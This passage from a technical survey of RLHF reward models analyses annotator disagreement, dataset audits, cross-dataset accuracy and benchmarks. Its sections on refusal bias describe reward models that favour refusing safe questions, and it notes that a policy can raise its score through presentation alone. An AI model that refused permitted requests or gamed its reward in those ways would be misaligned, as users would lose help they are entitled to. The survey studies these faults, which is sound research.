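A later result also fits poorly with the simple calculation. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on Anthropic's data and measured the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly picked positive example scores above a randomly picked negative one. From the text alone, every model scored below 0.74. Adding four simple features (length, signs of refusal, toxicity, and similarity between prompt and response) raised the best result to 0.84. If errors were equal and independent, this measure could not exceed 0.755, the same ceiling as for accuracy. Crowdworkers' choices may therefore be more predictable than their agreement with researchers implies, though Oprea and Bâra removed inconsistent samples before training, which may have made the task easier.

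Shared errors also make high agreement harder to interpret. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) had people and an AI system jointly annotate *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a successor to BeaverTails, and report much better consistency. Consistency could have improved because there were fewer mistakes or because people and the system made the same ones, and an agreement rate alone is not enough to determine which.

### Mistakes and differences of opinion

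The calculation also assumes that a right answer exists. If 75.5% of people prefer short answers and 24.5% prefer long ones, two people picked at random will again agree 63% of the time, and the best possible accuracy is again 75.5%, even though nobody has made a mistake.

How to handle disagreement depends on whether annotators are making errors or differ in taste. If they err independently and each is right with probability 0.755, a majority vote of three is right about 85% of the time, so collecting more labels helps. If they differ in taste, the vote only shows which preference is more common among them. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) classifies the causes of disagreement by whether they lie in the data, the task or the annotators. It makes a related distinction between random variation and systematic variation, which a model can learn.

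Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs on which annotators chose opposite responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. These made up 24% of HelpSteer2 and 39% of MultiPref. In 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs and 11% of all MultiPref pairs, each response had someone who found it significantly better. The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs and assigned causes, often more than one to a pair. The main ones were:

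| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Choice between two refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste and unclear prompts, which seems right for the two datasets they studied, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. One MultiPref prompt, for example, asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other 53, and it is hard to see which would be "correct" to prefer. But classifying the causes of disagreement takes judgement, and three of the researchers agreed only moderately when they did it. Nearly a quarter of the contested HelpSteer2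 pairs also contain errors, which some annotators may have missed.

In Safe RLHF, crowdworkers labelled helpfulness and safety separately. Researchers checked 10% of the work and approved at least 90% of what they checked, but workers disagreed on 31% of the helpfulness comparisons. If each comparison had one right answer, one of the two workers would be wrong in every disagreement, so at least 15.5% of the labels would be wrong and careful inspectors could approve no more than 84.5%. An approval rate of 90% is possible only if the inspectors sometimes accepted either answer, were lenient, or saw an easier sample.

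Dai and colleagues also had workers label responses from the first round with a single overall preference. Agreement fell to 61.7%, and approval to below 80%. A worker choosing between a more helpful response and a safer one must decide how much each quality counts, and people weigh them differently. Asking about the objectives separately removes that source of disagreement from the labels. The developer then makes the trade-off by choosing a weight or a safety limit.

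Researchers also find differences between individuals when they can follow each annotator across many comparisons. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) does this for Community Alignment, a dataset that records who gave each label. Annotators as a group strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. No other feature in the study divided annotators as much.

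Standard training mostly discards information about how much annotators disagree. Developers commonly keep only the majority label, so a 3–2 split and a 5–0 vote become the same training example. When Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on majority labels, the models favoured one response about as strongly on contested pairs as on agreed ones. Training on every individual label did not fix this.

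### What annotators chose in the harmlessness data

Agreement rates do not reveal what kind of response the annotators picked. For Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which workers marked the more harmful reply and the other one became the "harmless" choice, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) went and looked, in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. They read 400 conversations to work out a set of categories, then sorted about 4,200 randomly sampled preferred replies, a tenth of the total:

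- 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused on safety grounds or explained why the subject was harmful;
- 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question, producing nonsense or not understanding;
- 43.7% were harmful, and had presumably won because the other reply was worse.

Only about one in eight of the replies that a harmlessness model learns to score higher is what most people would call a good, safe answer. The exact shares are less certain because the researchers did the sorting themselves, labelled each conversation once, and counted direct answers to red-teaming prompts as harmful even when the prompt was innocuous. For example, one worker asked what the model would write with alphabet soup, and another asked whether time only flows forward.

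The audit covers the preferred replies but not the rejected ones, and a reward model learns from the difference between them. If confused replies are just as common among the rejected ones, a model won't learn from the labels to favour confusion. Chehbouni and colleagues trained small language models on the data, and "sorry" appeared in 20% of the outputs of a GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset, against 0.1% for one trained on the helpfulness half. This suggests that the labels may favour apologies, but the models first learned to imitate the preferred replies, and they could have picked up the apologies from that alone.

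Buyl and colleagues tried to measure how often human labels conflict with stated principles. They had GPT-4o judge which of two responses better followed each of 21 principles from an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI. They then selected the pairs where at least one principle favoured one response and none favoured the other. The human label favoured the other response in 28.9% of such pairs in Anthropic's harmlessness data. In the Peking University data, it did so in 14.4% of such pairs for overall preference, 14.0% for safety and 20.0% for helpfulness.

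These rates don't measure how often the labels are wrong, because the annotators were not using these principles and GPT-4o applied them in its own way. On the Anthropic pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also disagreed with GPT-4o in 9.3% of cases, and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%. The helpfulness figure is especially hard to interpret as an error rate, because a worker ranking helpfulness alone is supposed to ignore whether a response does harm.

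The gap between the two datasets is still large, and GPT-4o judged both. The gap fits how the labels were made, since Anthropic left "harmful" undefined and the Peking University annotators worked from listed categories of harm. Buyl and colleagues also found that three reward models trained on Anthropic's data went against the principles in 21% to 23% of cases, less often than the human labels did. Some of the human labels that went against the principles were therefore probably random errors that training averaged out. The models' remaining departures from the principles are a mixture of their own errors and patterns they learned from the labels.

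### What differs between datasets

Researchers have also tried to identify the preferences reflected in a whole dataset's labels. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses the labels into a short list of written principles, which can expose biases in the annotation. Movva and colleagues convert each response's text into a numerical representation, take the difference between the two responses in a pair, and train a small network to represent that difference using a few of 32 features. A language model then describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how much the feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

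The analysis covered seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. In Anthropic's data, engaging with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's win rate by 14 percentage points. On LMArena, a site where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points, and the rejected refusals were often correct responses to toxic prompts. Jokes raised a response's win rate on Reddit but lowered it in Anthropic's data. Pooling such datasets, which is common practice, trains a reward model on contradictory preferences about the same behaviour.

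The features are correlations, and they account for only about two-thirds of a conventional reward model's improvement over chance. However, a practical test supported the LMArena finding. The team swapped the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, then retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on the safety part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark, where guessing scores 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no loss elsewhere.

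In Anthropic's data, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question counted against a response by 14 points, whereas Chehbouni and colleagues found many confused replies among the preferred ones. Both findings can be true because about 73% of the dataset is helpfulness data, where "I don't know" is usually the worse answer, while in the red-teaming part it may be preferred to a harmful answer. Separate helpfulness and harmlessness models could therefore score the same sentence in opposite ways, which would explain some of the measured trade-off between the objectives.

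In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five public datasets by using an existing reward model, FsfairX, to score both responses in every pair. In four of the datasets, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the chosen response scored higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The labels matched the scores more often in the fifth, which contains only code. The team interprets the mismatches as a sign that many labels are wrong.

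The grader is itself a reward model trained on preference datasets, so its rate of agreement with the labels cannot show which of them makes more errors. If the labels are right 90% of the time and the grader 80%, and their errors are independent, they agree on 74% of pairs. They would also agree on 74% if the labels were right 80% of the time and the grader 90%. If the grader learned from the same data, or from annotators with the same habits, it will also approve of labels that share its mistakes. Djuhera and colleagues got similar results with a second reward model, so the results are not peculiar to FsfairX, but the two models could share a bias.

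They also found some independent evidence. They used the scores, together with ratings of prompt quality and task type, to assemble a new mixture 30% smaller than the best of the five datasets. Language models trained on it did better on key benchmarks, many of which have fixed answers. The filtering evidently removed some unhelpful data, though the mixture also changed the balance of tasks. Benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding are also a poor guide to whether the remaining labels reflect people's preferences about tone or safety.

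Even accurate labels don't determine how a reward model will score text unlike anything the annotators saw. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked, so the annotators were reasonably marking down a digression. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, because three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on their choices might learn to mark down digressions, or to mark down sustainability even when a user asks about it. Both rules fit the labels, so only testing the trained model on new prompts can show which one it learned.

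## Accuracy on the same dataset and on others

A reward model's pairwise accuracy depends heavily on where the test comparisons come from. High accuracy on comparisons from the annotators who labelled its training data shows that the model has learned their habits of judgment. Finding out whether those habits apply more widely requires data from other people and other systems.

### Training on one objective, testing on the other

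In 2022 Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on eleven mixtures of Anthropic's helpfulness and red-teaming datasets. The share of red-teaming data rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Each mixture contained 42,000 comparisons, so the amount of data could not explain any difference in the results.

Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons or only on harmlessness comparisons had accuracy far below chance on the other dataset. A model trained only on helpfulness, for example, usually gave the more harmful reply the higher score. Adding some of the missing data fixed this, and large models were much less sensitive than small ones to the exact proportions. When Bai and colleagues kept the data fixed and raised the weight on the harmlessness part of the loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest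 model and 1.5% for the largest. They suggest that a reward model in effect first classifies the request and then applies the matching standard, and that larger models are better at classifying.

Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, give exact figures for the cost of mixing. They trained one reward model on each of five datasets, including Anthropic's two, and another on all five together. The accuracies on Anthropic's data were:

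| Base model | Helpful, specialist | Helpful, mixed | Harmless, specialist | Harmless, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 67.8% | 65.0% | 69.1% | 64.6% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.1% | 66.5% | 70.8% | 66.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 73.1% | 72.1% | 74.8% | 72.7% |

The loss on harmlessness shrank from 4.5 points to 2.1 as the models grew, although the largest model also comes from a different family. But mixing sometimes helped. On a dataset of answers to web-search questions, the mixed 7-billion-parameter model beat the specialist by about 5 points. A naive average of the five specialists did badly everywhere. Its accuracy on harmlessness was 54% at the largest size, roughly as expected if some of the specialists rank answers in opposite orders.

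The conflict seems to be specific to helpfulness and harmlessness. When Bai and colleagues added comparisons of summaries to the helpfulness and red-teaming data, their large models lost no accuracy on any of the three kinds of data.

### Better responses are harder to compare

Anthropic's final reward model was trained on data from every stage of the project. In held-out helpfulness comparisons, it picked the preferred reply 74% of the time when the replies came from the initial model, 70% when an earlier reward model had picked them as the best of several, and 67% when they came from models already trained with RLHF.

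Bai and colleagues saw the same decline when they kept only pairs in which both replies scored above some threshold and then raised the threshold. They give three possible reasons: telling two good replies apart may take more ability, the training data contains fewer good replies, and two high-scoring replies tend to have similar scores. The third would lower accuracy even for a reward model equally reliable at every level of quality, so the drop from 74% to 67% is not purely a measure of lower reliability on better replies.

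The team also checked calibration. For a model trained only on helpfulness, the share of people preferring the higher-scoring reply closely followed the Bradley–Terry prediction. The mixed model was slightly under-confident. Where a score gap implied a 73% chance, for example, people chose the higher-scoring reply somewhat more often. These results are for replies like those in the training data, and calibration was worse at high scores.

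Zeng and colleagues measured calibration with the *expected calibration error*. They sorted predictions into ten bands by confidence and found the gap in each band between the average predicted probability and the share of predictions that were correct. They then averaged the gaps, weighting each band by the number of predictions in it. If the average predicted probability in a band is 85% and 75% of the predictions are correct, the gap is 10 percentage points. In their smaller models, the usual problem with varied preference data was that scores were too extreme, the opposite of what Anthropic found.

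### Llama 2's cross-tests

Touvron and colleagues tested Meta's two reward models, and three outside models, on several datasets in 2023. The percentages below are pairwise accuracies.

| Reward model | Meta helpfulness | Meta safety | Anthropic helpful | Anthropic harmless | OpenAI summaries | Stanford (Reddit replies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's helpfulness model | 63.2 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 71.0 | 75.5 | 80.0 |
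| Meta's safety model | 56.2 | 64.5 | 55.4 | 74.7 | 71.7 | 65.2 |
| Open Assistant | 53.8 | 53.4 | 67.7 | 68.4 | 71.7 | 55.0 |
| SteamSHP-XL | 52.8 | 43.8 | 66.8 | 34.2 | 54.7 | 75.7 |
| GPT-4, asked to choose | 58.6 | 58.1 | – | – | – | – |

Each of Meta's models did best on its own objective, but the gaps were uneven. The helpfulness model came within 2 points of the safety model on Meta's safety data, while the safety model trailed by 7 points on Meta's helpfulness data and by almost 17 on Anthropic's. Training data may explain the difference, since the safety model was trained on little helpfulness data and the helpfulness model on a much broader mix. The results therefore don't necessarily show that a model that judges helpfulness well also judges safety well.

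Both models had also trained on public data, including Anthropic's, so the right-hand columns are weak evidence of their accuracy on unfamiliar datasets. The helpfulness model's 71.0% on Anthropic's harmless set, for example, does not show how a model trained only on helpfulness would score there. Anthropic's own experiment is better evidence of that, and in it such a model scored worse than chance.

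The safety model scored 64.5% on Meta's own safety set and 74.7% on Anthropic's harmless set. Meta's pairs may be harder, since both replies had the same safety label in 82% of them. If the test set had the same make-up and the model ranked every pair with different labels correctly, an accuracy of about 57% on the remaining pairs would give 64.5% overall.

Accuracy also varied with how strongly the annotator preferred one reply:

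| Model and test set | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model, Meta safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% |
| Helpfulness model, Meta safety | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% |
| Helpfulness model, Meta helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% |
| Safety model, Meta helpfulness | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% |

The safety model's average accuracy of 64.5% is lower than its accuracy on the "slightly better" pairs, so close calls must make up much of the test set. People also agree less on close calls, which limits how accurate any model can be. The safety model nearly always picked the safer response when the difference was clear, but when one response was clearly more helpful, it picked the wrong one over a third of the time.

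Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on pairs where one reply is clearly better matters most for improving the chat model. That is reasonable early in training, when the chat model still writes plainly bad replies. Later, most choices are between two decent replies, and the reward model does little better than guessing on those pairs.

### What a score below 50% means

SteamSHP-XL, which was trained on helpfulness data that included votes on Reddit replies, scored 34.2% on Anthropic's harmless set. On a test of 1,000 pairs, random guessing would score below 47% only about 3% of the time, and would almost never score as low as 34%.

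Reversing all of SteamSHP's choices would raise its accuracy to 65.8%, so its scores do carry information about which reply people considered more harmful, but it tends to score that reply higher. Random mistakes could not produce this pattern, because they pull accuracy towards 50% but not below it. The model has learned a consistent preference, perhaps for full and direct answers, and in this dataset the fuller answer to a dangerous request is usually the one annotators marked as worse.

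The labels were evidently the right way round, since the Open Assistant model scored 68.4% on the same set. A mix-up could otherwise have explained the result, and it would be an easy mistake to make with red-teaming data, where annotators chose the worse reply.

Average accuracy does not measure how often helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Suppose a helpfulness scorer is right about harmlessness 80% of the time when the two objectives favour the same reply, and 20% of the time when they favour different ones. It would score 34.2% overall if the objectives conflicted in about 76% of pairs, and 55.4% if they conflicted in 41%. The second figure is the same as the safety model's result on Anthropic's helpful set. Accuracy can therefore be slightly above chance even when the objectives conflict often, and someone who attributed the low score to noise alone might try to raise it by collecting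 more data of the same kind.

### The shared benchmarks

Many newer preference datasets came without a test set, and developers tended to compare their reward models on whatever older data was available. Since 2024, several groups have published common tests. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first, RewardBench. RM-Bench and *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed within the year. A revised version, RewardBench 2, appeared in 2025, and *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MRMBench.

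| Benchmark | What it contains | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | About 3,000 pairs on chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning, plus older test sets | Pairs built so that one response is better for a known reason, with human checks |
| RM-Bench | Correct and subtly wrong answers, each in plainer and more elaborate styles | Known or checked correctness |
| RMB | Over 18,000 pairs in 37 helpfulness and 12 harmlessness scenarios | GPT-4 scores, with a human check of 200 pairs |
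| RewardBench 2 | New prompts, mostly with one good response among four | Automatic checks, language-model judges and manual review, depending on the subject |
| MRMBench | Single responses labelled on harmlessness and five other qualities | Existing labels from PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer |

The labels in RewardBench and RMB mean different things. A RewardBench coding pair contains working code and code with a bug, so a perfect reward model should always prefer the working code. Most of RMB's labels come from GPT-4's ratings of two responses to a real user's request on a five-point scale, so even a perfect reward model might disagree with some of them.

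For example, ArmoRM, the 19-output model that led RewardBench in 2024, scored 97% on ordinary chat and on reasoning, but 74% on the older test sets, where the labels are mostly people's preferences. Many of the chat pairs are easy because they compare a response from a strong model, such as GPT-4 Turbo, with one from a weak model, such as Alpaca-7B.

On safety, ArmoRM scored 92% on RewardBench and 66% on RMB. Much of RewardBench's safety section tests only whether the model prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. RMB is broader. It also tests whether the model prefers the better of two harmless replies, and its scenarios call for different kinds of reply. A request for help with a violent crime calls for a firm refusal, while a reply to someone talking about self-harm should also show care. RMB's labels are less certain, however. When Zhou and colleagues had people label 200 pairs sampled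 from the two benchmarks, the labelers agreed with 89% of RewardBench's harmlessness labels and 78% of RMB's.

#### Refusing too much or too little

RewardBench's safety section includes 250 harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. A reward model that always scores refusals above answers does well on the dangerous prompts and badly on these.

| Reward model | Refusal preferred, dangerous requests | Refusal preferred, offensive requests | Answer preferred, harmless questions |
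|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 93.0% | 97.0% | 87.2% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 84.0% | 97.0% | 93.6% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0% | 83.0% | 41.6% |
| UltraRM-13B | 18.0% | 21.0% | 94.8% |

UltraRM scored the harmful answer higher on 82% of dangerous requests. Qwen tends to make the opposite error, scoring refusals higher even when the request is safe. Both models fell below chance on part of the test because, like SteamSHP, they apply one objective's standard to prompts that call for the other's. ArmoRM and Starling show that a single reward model can handle both kinds of prompt fairly well, at least when the right answer is as clear as it is in this test.

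The overall safety averages, 76% for Qwen and 54% for UltraRM, do not show that a policy trained with Qwen might refuse too much and one trained with UltraRM too little. Lambert and colleagues also found that changing the data can shift this balance even when the training method stays the same. Two versions of the Zephyr chat model, which differ only in how their developers filtered the preference data, scored 74% and 61% on safety.

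#### Well-written answers to the wrong question

Some of RewardBench's hard chat pairs include a polished response that answers a slightly different question. Starling-RM-34B scored 31% on one group of these pairs, compared with 91% on ordinary pairs from the same source. RM-Bench tests for a similar weakness by presenting the wrong answer in a more impressive style than the right one. Even the best models it covered in 2024 averaged about 47% under those conditions, slightly worse than guessing.

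If a helpfulness scorer prefers the better-presented response regardless of whether it answers the question, a policy can raise its score by changing its presentation. RewardBench 2 was even harder. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it on average than on the original RewardBench, partly because they had to pick one response out of four.

#### Do models that judge helpfulness well judge harmlessness badly?

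Zhou and colleagues found that among RMB's ten highest-ranked models, the rankings on helpfulness and on harmlessness had a correlation of −0.57. They take this as evidence of a trade-off between the two abilities. Some pairs of models fit the description:

| Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.8% | 76.4% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 81.8% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 81.4% |
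| Starling-RM-34B | 77.4% | 79.5% |

The correlation of −0.57 is weak evidence of a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, because with only ten models it is not significant at the usual 5% level. Choosing the ten models with the best overall scores also tends to create a negative correlation, since a model that is mediocre on one objective can make the list only by being strong on the other. Across all 19 models on the leaderboard, the published pairwise accuracies for the two objectives have a positive correlation of about 0.7, so better reward models are generally better at both, and any trade-off appears only among the best.

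About half of the judges were chat models, such as GPT-4o and Claude, that read two responses and named the better one. Because of their safety training, they sometimes declined to choose between responses about harmful subjects, so a low harmlessness score can reflect refusals as well as poor judgement. GPT-4o, which came first overall, may have benefited from labels written by GPT-4 Turbo, a closely related model.

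Accuracy varied more between scenarios for harmlessness than for helpfulness. All the models were weak on privacy and intellectual property. On sexual content, some exceeded 70% while others fell below chance, which suggests that their developers had different policies on what to allow. A single harmlessness score averages over these differences.

RMB has a second, stricter test that resembles best-of-n sampling. The judge is given one good response and at least two worse ones, and passes only if it ranks the good one above all the others. GPT-4o's helpfulness score fell from 81.5% on the first test to 63.9% on this one, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harmlessness score fell from 76.4% to 51.8%. Drops of this size are expected. If a judge is right about 80% of pairs and its errors are independent, it will rank the good response above two worse ones 64% of the time and above three 51% of the time.

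#### Looking inside the model

In MRMBench, Huo and colleagues test a reward model without using pairs of responses. They freeze the model and train a small classifier on the internal representation from which the model computes its score. The classifier predicts, for example, whether a response is harmful or harmless. If it succeeds, the representation contains that information, though the reward model may not use it in its score. The benchmark also covers helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

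In the version with two classes, no model ranked near the top on every quality. Accuracy on harmlessness ranged from 54.5%, for UltraRM and a small model, RM-Gemma-2B, to 90.9%. A baseline built on the Llama 2 chat model of UltraRM's size reached 78.1%. UltraRM's poor safety results on RewardBench may therefore reflect more than a score with the wrong sign, since a classifier that could reverse the sign still found almost no information about harmlessness in UltraRM's representation.

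The benchmark's other figures call for some caution. Five reward models have the same accuracy on complexity, 90.9%. Most likely, the classifier predicted the more common label every time, and in that case the high accuracy is not evidence that the reward models can judge complexity. The two identical scores of 54.5% on harmlessness probably have the same cause, but they are still informative because other models did far better on the same examples.

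### A check against users' votes in 2026

*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two recent reward models with the votes of users on Arena (formerly LMArena). One is Arena's own model, which has 32 billion parameters and was trained on more than five million human preferences. The other is Skywork-Reward-V2, a public model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often each model picked the response the user had voted for, excluding ties.

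| Subject of the prompt | Arena's model | Public model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert subjects | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests | 74.2% | 59.6% |

The samples are small, between 120 and 376 pairs, so each figure could be off by about four to eight points, but the public model was less accurate in every subject. Arena trained its own model on human preferences and then tested it on its own users, so the public model may not be worse in general. The results suggest that a reward model benefits greatly from a large amount of data from the population it is tested on, and that without such data a modern reward model can still do only modestly better than chance on everyday requests.

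The same two reward models also ranked chatbots differently. Li and colleagues used each to score responses from 18 chatbots, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and ranked the chatbots by those scores. In coding, mathematics and expert subjects, the rankings from Arena's model correlated with the site's public leaderboards at 0.85 to 0.87, while those from the public model correlated at 0.51, 0.54 and 0.25, respectively. On everyday requests, the two reward models' rankings correlated with each other at 0.25.

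Average reward scores, which a measured Pareto front uses to compare policies, can therefore be misleading. Averaging over many prompts removes random errors but not any consistent preference for one model's style. The comparison included no harmlessness judgements, however, so its result applies only to helpfulness.

### What pairwise accuracy leaves out

Accuracy counts every mistake equally. Suppose two reward models are each wrong on 20% of pairs. On those pairs, the first typically overrates the worse response by 0.2 points relative to the better one, and the second by 5 points. In training with a KL penalty whose coefficient β is 1, the first error multiplies the odds of the worse response by about 1.2, and the second by about 150.

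Anthropic's reward model scored 86% on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, above the 75% average that another group reported for people. But it was confidently wrong on three of the pairs. The worst mistake was on a question about how American presidential elections work. One response admitted to not knowing, and the other gave a fluent explanation containing errors, such as a total of 270 electors (there are 538). The model strongly preferred the fluent one. Bai and colleagues point out that a person wrote that response, so it was unlike anything in the model's training data.

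Accuracy on a fixed test set is also a poor guide to how well a reward model scores the responses that training will favour. Suppose that the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution, and that the reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. This reward model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, about as well as Anthropic's did. If it picks the highest-scoring of 16 responses, that response's score will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations of quality above the mean, but its true quality will be only about 1.25 above. The other half is error, because responses with large positive errors are more likely to be picked.

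Reinforcement learning changes what the policy writes, rather than only picking from a list of replies. Anthropic and Meta therefore collected fresh rounds of comparisons, but research on trade-offs with borrowed scorers usually skips this step. The two GPT-2 scorers are each about 73% accurate on replies in Anthropic's dataset from 2021 and 2022, but a Llama policy trained against them may write quite different replies.

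## What the models have learned to reward

Pairwise accuracy shows how often a reward model ranks two responses correctly, but not why. One response may be longer, more accurate and more confident than the other, and any of these differences could explain its higher score. Researchers therefore run controlled probes, changing one thing, such as the training data or the wording of a response, while keeping everything else the same. Probes can also help show whether a fault comes from the labels, the mix of training data or the original language model.

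### Refusing everything or answering everything

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models on Anthropic's data. They started from six small language models, three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, with up to 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each one on the helpfulness comparisons alone, on the red-teaming comparisons alone, and on both, with three random seeds for each. For each base model, the three versions differ only in their training data, so the data should explain any consistent difference in behaviour.

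The table gives average accuracy on some of the RewardBench pairs they used as tests.

| The better response | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses an unsafe request | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| Answers a safe question that contains alarming words | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| Refuses a dangerous request | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Comes from a much stronger chatbot | 87.4% | 17.8% | 88.4% |
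| Answers the actual question, not a similar one | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |

The harmlessness-only models scored the refusal higher on 98.7% of the unsafe requests in the first row, but also on 94.2% of the safe questions. The figures for the helpfulness-only models were also close, at 11.5% and 8.6%. Only the models trained on both kinds of data showed a large difference between unsafe and safe requests, at 86% and 36%.

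The fault lies in what the training data covers, and it can occur even when every label is correct. Anthropic's red-teamers were trying to provoke bad behaviour, so their data probably contains few requests for which a full answer is the better reply, and a model loses little accuracy by always scoring the refusal higher. A larger network did not fix this. The harmlessness-only version of the largest SmolLM2 got only 4.4% of the safe questions right.

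These results matter for research that borrows the two GPT-2-large scorers, because Tanwar and Atanasova trained their own versions from the same base model on the same two halves of Anthropic's data. Their versions have similar held-out accuracy to the borrowed scorers, at 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness, and their harmlessness version got 3.2% of the safe questions right. The borrowed harmlessness scorer is a different model, but it very likely also rewards refusals of safe requests. If so, a Pareto front between the two scores partly measures how often a policy refuses, whether or not the request is dangerous.

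The harmlessness-only models were better than the helpfulness-only ones at rejecting an answer to the wrong question. Tanwar and Atanasova take this as a sign that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to misleading responses. But the harmlessness-only models also scored the weaker chatbot's answer higher 82% of the time. If they generally give lower scores to full, polished answers, that would explain both results.

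A high benchmark score can hide a reward model's preference for refusals. *UNMASK* (2026) looked for surface features that predict the preferred answer in RewardBench 2, without testing any reward model. In the safety part, apologetic refusal wording identified the preferred answer with 100% precision. A reward model that had learned only to reward apologies could therefore score well on that part.

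### What mixing the data costs

Tanwar and Atanasova measured what a mixed model loses by taking the responses that at least one single-objective model had scored correctly and calculating the share that the mixed model also scored correctly. This share, which they call retention, averaged 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. They interpret the loss as interference between the objectives.

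The standard behind that apparent loss of about 40% is nearly impossible to meet. If one model always favours refusing and another always favours answering, one of them will be right about every pair of a refusal and an answer, without assessing the request. Retention is then little more than the mixed model's accuracy. On the safe questions, for example, retention was 68% and accuracy was 64%.

Accuracy on held-out Anthropic data is a simpler measure. The mixed version of the smallest SmolLM2 was about 6 points less accurate than the single-objective versions, but for the largest the gap was only about 1 point. Zeng and colleagues also found that the gap narrowed with size. GPT-2 large is an exception, losing about 6 points. Mixing reduces accuracy, but much of the reduction may come from training a very small network on two standards.

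Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the source of the interference inside the networks. A neuron is a unit in one of a network's layers, and its activation measures how strongly it responds to a text. For each single-objective model, they averaged each neuron's activation over the data for that objective and selected the 10% of neurons with the highest averages. They then *ablated* those neurons (set their activations to zero) and repeated the tests.

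In the harmlessness-only models, ablation raised accuracy on the safe questions from 5.8% to about 33% and lowered accuracy on the matching unsafe requests from 98.7% to about 71%. In the helpfulness-only models, it lowered scores on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised scores on harmlessness tasks by about 5. The researchers conclude that neurons supporting one objective often suppress the other.

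The mirrored gains and losses are weak evidence of active suppression, because a weaker signal could also explain them. Ablation shrank the scores towards zero, and a model with a weaker signal will drift towards 50% whether it started above or below it. Almost all the two-way tests moved in that direction. The selected neurons clearly matter, though, because ablating randomly chosen ones had less effect.

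The overlap between the two sets of neurons is more informative. About half of the neurons in either set belonged to both, compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. Some of the excess may be unrelated to preferences, though, because both reward models began as copies of the same language model and may have inherited the same highly active neurons.

Ablating the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Ablating the neurons specific to one objective never lowered scores by more than 1.2 points. With an overlap of one half, the shared group is about twice as large as either of the others, which hardly explains so big a difference.

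Shared neurons could help both objectives, for instance by recognising what a request is about. To test this, the researchers used *activation patching*. They copied the shared neurons' activations into the mixed model, first from the helpfulness model and separately from the harmlessness model, and recorded whether accuracy on each task rose or fell. A task scored +1 if both patches moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks the average was −0.5, compared with +0.375 for random neurons, so the shared neurons seem to carry conflicting information. On helpfulness tasks the average was −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons, which is too close to zero to show much.

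All this evidence comes from one dataset and from networks much smaller than the leading reward models. However, developers had used that dataset to train more than 500 publicly available reward models by October 2026.

### Rewriting a response without changing its meaning

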